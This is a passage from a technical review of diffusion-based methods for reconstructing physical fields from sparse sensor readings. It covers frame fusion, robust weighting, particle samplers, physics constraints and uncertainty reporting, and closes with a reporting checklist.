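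An experiment that seems to count against choosing measurements by uncertainty may have used the wrong formula. In *Actively Inferring Optimal Measurement Sequences*, Higham, Henderson and Murray-Smith (2025) used a variational autoencoder to decide which light pattern a single-pixel camera should project next. They compared three criteria on ten small images of clothing. The criterion meant to reduce uncertainty most gave the worst reconstructions, and they suggest that it made the search get stuck early. But their printed formula for this criterion has the opposite sign from their definition, so it selects the measurement that reduces uncertainty least. If their program used the printed formula, poor reconstructions are to be expected.

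A more basic weakness of choosing sensors by model uncertainty is that the uncertainty may be wrong. If an under-dispersed sampler gives x₂ a variance of 0.01, the rule puts the second sensor on x₁, where it is nearly useless. Similarly, if the prior contains no storms, the model's uncertainty gives no reason to put a sensor where it could detect one. It therefore seems sensible to place some sensors without using the model, for example in the largest gaps between existing sensors. New sensors also cost money, and a neural network trained on the old layout may need retraining.

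### Combining successive frames

Taking more readings at the same place reduces noise but leaves the null space unchanged. If the two-value field stays constant and the sensor on x₁ takes unlimited readings, the variance of x₂ falls to 0.19 when ρ = 0.9 but only to 0.99 when ρ = 0.1. Motion can reveal parts of the field that the sensors missed. If the wind carries the wave sin(πx/Δ) along by Δ/2 between two frames, sensors that measured zero in the first frame measure peaks and troughs in the second. To use this, a method needs information about how the field changes over time.

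Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, combine frames as follows:

1. Describe each frame by a fixed set of coefficients, and use DPS to draw samples of them from that frame's readings.
2. Predict the same coefficients from earlier frames, assuming that they change smoothly.
3. Average the two estimates, giving more weight to the one with less variance. This is a form of Kalman filter.
4. When later frames arrive, work backwards and revise the earlier estimates.

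In one test, the sensors covered only a small window, which circled the field three times. The table gives root-mean-square errors.

| Field | Each frame alone | With earlier frames | With earlier and later frames | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated swimming particles | 0.577 | 0.510 | 0.476 | 0.655 |
| Speed of sound in the Pacific | 0.141 | 0.112 | 0.088 | 0.153 |
| Simulated supernova | 0.414 | 0.342 | 0.318 | 0.321 |

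Using all the frames reduced the error by 18% to 38%, but the full improvement comes only after the later readings arrive, which is too late for a warning. TRACE also did worse than a competing method when ten frames in a row were missing from the ocean data (0.124 against 0.092) or the supernova data (0.358 against 0.320).

Step 3 can make estimates of unsupported detail too certain, because the samples from a frame already include the prior and so aren't independent evidence about coefficients that the frame didn't measure. Suppose earlier frames put a coefficient at 1 with variance 0.2, and the current frame contains no information about it, so the samples follow a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging with the standard weights gives 0.83 with variance 0.17, so the estimate has moved towards the prior and become more certain without any new information. Zhang and colleagues can give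 the samples less weight, but the same setting also reduces the influence of coefficients that the frame did measure.

### Making the prior's step more cautious

Approximate guidance can add detail that the readings contradict or don't support, and several methods change the sampler to prevent this. Cas-Sensing, for instance, fixes the coarse structure first. *Robust Prior Update* (RPU), by Jin and colleagues, leaves the guidance in DPS alone and changes the ordinary denoising step, where the prior adds its detail. Each step goes as follows:

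1. Find the direction in which the ordinary denoising step would move the current sample.
2. Move a short distance the opposite way, to a probe point. The distance is proportional to the random noise in that step.
3. Run the denoising step from the probe point and record how far and in which direction it moves.
4. Apply that movement to the original sample.
5. Apply the usual DPS correction, using a denoised estimate based on the network's output at the probe point.

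They tested RPU on 1,000 photographs of faces with a square covering a quarter of each image removed. Three readers compared the results with those of ordinary DPS without seeing the true image. A majority preferred RPU for 68 faces and DPS for 6, and the remaining 926 were ties. RPU therefore won 91.9% of the decided cases. When readers could see the true image, a majority preferred RPU for 102 faces and DPS for 10, with 888 ties.

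Squared error fell by about 14%, but the images became less realistic as a collection, with the FID rising from 45.4 to 50.4. RPU may be returning something closer to the posterior mean. With a Gaussian prior, the probe point is farther from the prior's mean than the sample is, so the denoiser pulls harder towards that mean there. This would reduce both the error and the variation between samples. Jin and colleagues didn't report how much the samples varied, so it isn't clear whether RPU improves the posterior or narrows it.

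Results on faces are also weak evidence for scientific fields, because faces all share the same layout and much of the missing part can be inferred from the rest of the photograph. On a broader collection of photographs, RPU's advantage nearly vanished, with readers preferring RPU in 20 cases and DPS in 16. RPU also runs the denoising network at least twice per step instead of once.

### Correcting another network's output

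Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS*, first enhance a low-quality MRI scan with a conditional network, which may introduce hallucinations. They then add noise to the result and remove it with a guided diffusion model, choosing the starting noise level for each scan. DynamicDPS improved estimates of the volume of important brain tissues by more than 15%, using 5% of the sampling steps that ordinary diffusion methods need.

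Adding more noise removes more of the first network's false detail, but replaces it with a new draw from the prior, which the measurements don't support either. For a pattern in the null space with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the average share that survives is ᾱ, the share of signal variance left after adding noise. On average, starting at ᾱ = 0.9 keeps 90% of a false pattern, and starting at ᾱ = 0.5 keeps half.

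The conference's published peer reviews raise two concerns about the evidence. The researchers judged the results on real scans only by eye, and they used the similarity measure SSIM both to guide the reconstruction and to evaluate it. They replied that the real low-quality and high-quality scans were not aligned well enough for a numerical comparison, and noted that LPIPS, which was not part of the guidance, improved more than SSIM did (17.5% against 10.4%).

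### When the noise model is wrong

A faulty sensor can create false structure far from its own location. In the two-value field with ρ = 0.9, a faulty reading of 10 moves the estimate of x₂ to 7.2. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Stability and Robustness of Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems*, limit this effect by multiplying each reading's contribution to the mismatch by a weight

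w(r) = 1 / √(1 + r²/c²)

where r is the residual and c is a threshold set from the residuals at each step. A reading with a small residual keeps nearly its full weight. As the residual grows, the pull on the sample levels off at what an ordinary residual of c/2 would exert.

They tested the weights on an imaging problem that reconstructs an object from scattered waves. The table gives PSNR in decibels for two samplers.

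| Actual noise | DPS | DPS with weights | PnP-DM | PnP-DM with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, as assumed | 26.26 | 26.01 | 25.77 | 23.94 |
| Heavy-tailed | 21.53 | 23.84 | 20.38 | 22.15 |
| Some readings badly wrong | 19.37 | 25.24 | 15.33 | 23.45 |

The weights helped greatly when some readings were badly wrong. When the noise was as assumed, they made DPS only slightly worse but raised PnP-DM's squared error by about half.

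In a sparse network, the method may also mistake a real storm for a sensor fault. If only one station records the storm, its reading will disagree with a prior in which storms are rare, and there is often no neighbouring station to check it against. Anyone who uses these weights should therefore list the readings that received low ones.

### Running many samples together

*Sequential Monte Carlo* corrects approximate guidance by running many samples, called particles, together. At each step, it weights each particle to compensate for the error in the guidance, then copies particles with high weights and discards those with low weights. As the number of particles grows, the results approach the true posterior, assuming the learned prior is correct. Luhuan Wu, Brian Trippe and colleagues introduced one example, the twisted diffusion sampler (TDS), in 2023.

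Selecting among particles addresses the problem of samples that end up in clusters the readings exclude. In the earlier example, x₀ was +1 or −1 and a precise sensor read 1. That reading is e²⁰⁰ times less probable for −1 than for +1, so the final selection will almost never keep a particle near −1. DPS cannot discard a sample that is stuck near −1.

The main drawback is computation. With 64 particles and 1,000 steps, one run takes 64,000 network evaluations. Small populations can also miss rare possibilities. If a storm has a posterior probability of 1%, 64 independent samples have only a 47% chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 samples. Copying makes this worse, because particles with a common ancestor aren't independent and may share a detail only because they inherited it. A guarantee for unlimited particles is therefore weak evidence about a run with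 16 or 64, as the coverage tests by Qiu and colleagues showed.

### Adding physical equations

Many physical fields obey known equations, which can rule out some reconstructions that fit the sensor data. The usual approach is to penalise the *equation residual*, the amount by which a field violates the equation. In DiffusionPDE, such a penalty greatly reduced the error in the solution fields.

Tauberschmidt, Fellenz and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems*, apply the penalty after training, so sampling takes no longer than before. They measure residuals relative to those of simulations that follow the assumed equation. Fine-tuning reduced the average residual from 15 to 4.3 for damped waves and from 15.9 to 6.2 for a compressed elastic material. Matching known values exactly doesn't make the rest of the field physical.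 A competing method that set the boundary values exactly had no error at the boundary, but its point-by-point residual was 249, compared with 3.8 for the fine-tuned model.

The penalty can also make samples too similar. In a test on flow through porous rock, increasing the penalty lowered the residual but reduced the variety of the inferred rock properties.

A different problem is that fine-tuning with an incorrect equation can remove real effects. In the wave test, the training data included damping, but the equation used for fine-tuning did not. The researchers counted it as a success when the model moved towards undamped waves. If the real system is damped, the same procedure would replace correct damped waves with false undamped ones.

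### Fields that satisfy the equations and the sensors but are wrong

Even a correct equation and perfect sensors may not be enough. The wave equation, which describes sound and vibrating strings, is u_tt = c²u_xx, where c is now the wave speed. One of its solutions is

u(x, t) = sin(πx/Δ) · cos(πct/Δ)

This solution is zero at every sensor at all times. Adding any multiple of it to the true field gives another field that satisfies the equation and matches every reading, so neither check can detect the error. Knowing the complete initial field would rule out such errors, but sparse sensors don't measure all of it.

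The heat equation helps more, because it shrinks the same pattern to 0.7% of its initial size after a time Δ²/(2κ), where κ is the rate of diffusion. The equation then limits how large the false pattern can be, even though the sensors can't detect it. Poisson's equation with an unknown source rules out almost nothing, because every smooth field satisfies it for some source.

Tsao, Chaney and Veveakis (2026) enforce the assumed equation by design in *Learning Interpretable PDE Representations for Generative Reconstructions with Structured Sparsity*. Their model, LatentPDE, generates the equation's coefficients and source, and a solver computes the field from them. They compared LatentPDE with 3D-Var, the classical method from the weather studies, using observations at 5% of the points.

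| Equation | LatentPDE, better version | 3D-Var |
|---|---|---|
| Advection–diffusion | 0.103 | 0.112 |
| Klein–Gordon (a type of wave) | 0.601 | 0.605 |
| Helmholtz | 0.052 | 0.038 |

These are root-mean-square errors. LatentPDE matched the overall strength of fine structure much better for advection–diffusion, but obeying the equation exactly gave it little or no advantage in accuracy. The comparison was demanding because 3D-Var started from LatentPDE's own first estimates and received a more detailed initial field. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that different coefficients can explain the same sparse readings about equally well, and suggest using readings taken at several times to tell them apart.

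### Guidance from a fast simulator

A *neural operator* is a network that approximates a physical simulation in a small fraction of the computing time. Its prediction covers the whole field, so it can fill gaps between sensors, but the fine structure is usually too weak. *Correcting Neural Operator Spectral Bias via Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Sparse Observations* (Perrone, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the prediction as an additional noisy measurement in DPS. The method gives the prediction more weight at low frequencies, where the operator is accurate, and very little at high ones.

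They tested this on simulated earthquake waves at the ground surface. The table gives the relative root-mean-square error and the error in the strength of high-frequency motion, where a negative value means the motion is too weak.

| Method | Error, 5% of points | High-frequency strength, 5% | Error, 2% of points | High-frequency strength, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural operator alone | 0.224 | −24% | 0.224 | −24% |
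| DPS with sensors only | 0.217 | −23% | 0.280 | −56% |
| DPS, operator trusted equally at all frequencies | 0.180 | −21% | 0.203 | −25% |
| DPS, trust depends on frequency | 0.200 | 0% | 0.235 | +5% |

Frequency-dependent trust restored the right amount of fine motion, but the error rose by 11% with 5% of the points and by 16% with 2%. With 2%, the error was slightly higher than that of the operator alone. This fits the tradeoff between realism and accuracy, since fine motion of the right strength adds error if its peaks are in the wrong places. An engineer who needs realistic shaking for a building test might accept the extra error, but someone who needs the motion at a particular address probably shouldn't.

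The additional information also increased overconfidence when the operator was trusted equally at all frequencies. With 5% of the points, this method gave the narrowest intervals but the lowest coverage, 76.9% instead of the correct 95.4%. Coverage was 85.4% when trust varied with frequency and 84.2% with sensor data alone. All three methods were overconfident, even though the sensor data came from the same kind of simulation as the training data. The operator also needs the underground geology and the earthquake source as inputs, which are rarely known accurately for a real earthquake.

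### Choosing what to show

The choice of output can stop users from mistaking the prior's contribution for a measurement, although it can't add information. The table compares four kinds of output for the two-value field when the sensor on x₁ reads 1.5.

| Output | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | x₁ = 1.20, x₂ = 1.08 | x₁ = 1.20, x₂ = 0.12 |
| Standard deviation of many samples | 0.45 for x₁, 0.59 for x₂ | 0.45 for x₁, 1.00 for x₂ |
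| Map of the prior variance that remains | 20% for x₁, 35% for x₂ | 20% for x₁, 99% for x₂ |
| Resolution limited to what the data support | Average of x₁ and x₂: 1.14 ± 0.48 | x₁ = 1.20 ± 0.45, x₂ left blank |

The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error, but on its own it doesn't show that x₂ is almost unknown when ρ = 0.1. It also hides extremes, such as the roughly 3% chance in that case that x₂ exceeds 2, which matters if something breaks at that level. Samples give that probability, and they are the right output for any calculation that depends on peaks or on how values at different places vary together. But they take more computation, and people may treat the most striking sample as the answer.

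The map is the most direct warning about prior-supplied regions, but it can miss unsupported fine detail because it treats each point separately. When ρ = 0.9, it shows that the reading removed 65% of the variance of x₂, but the reading removed only 4% of the variance of x₁ − x₂, which is the fine detail in this field. The mean has x₁ slightly higher, but x₂ is higher in 39% of the samples. A useful map therefore also covers quantities at several scales, such as regional averages and differences between neighbouring points.

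Limiting the resolution removes this difference from the output. When ρ = 0.9, reporting the average of the two values works well, because the reading removed 76% of that average's variance. When ρ = 0.1, averaging would mix a measured value with an almost unknown one, so it is better to report x₁ and leave x₂ blank. The right resolution varies across a field and depends on both the prior and the sensor spacing. Limiting the resolution also removes some true detail, and users may mistake a smooth area for a calm one. Hatching or blank space avoids that mistake. If users need a complete map, a recent forecast may fill the blank areas better than the prior does, as the weather comparison suggested.

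### A reporting checklist

A paper or product that presents a reconstructed field should state:

- **Measurements:** where the sensors were, the forward model, the noise level and how anyone knows it, and any readings that the method gave a low weight.
- **Prior:** which fields the model learned from, and which plausible fields were missing.
- **Physics:** which equations the method imposed, and which sources, coefficients or initial conditions it had to guess.
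- **Output:** whether each picture is a mean, one sample or something else, how many samples the researchers drew, and how they chose the ones shown.
- **Support:** how much the readings reduced the prior variance, at several scales and distances from the sensors.
- **Uncertainty:** the coverage and width of the intervals at sensors left out of the reconstruction, with separate figures for remote ones.
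- **Important features:** for any detail that affects a conclusion, whether a realistic field without it fits the readings about as well, and whether the detail survives a change of prior.
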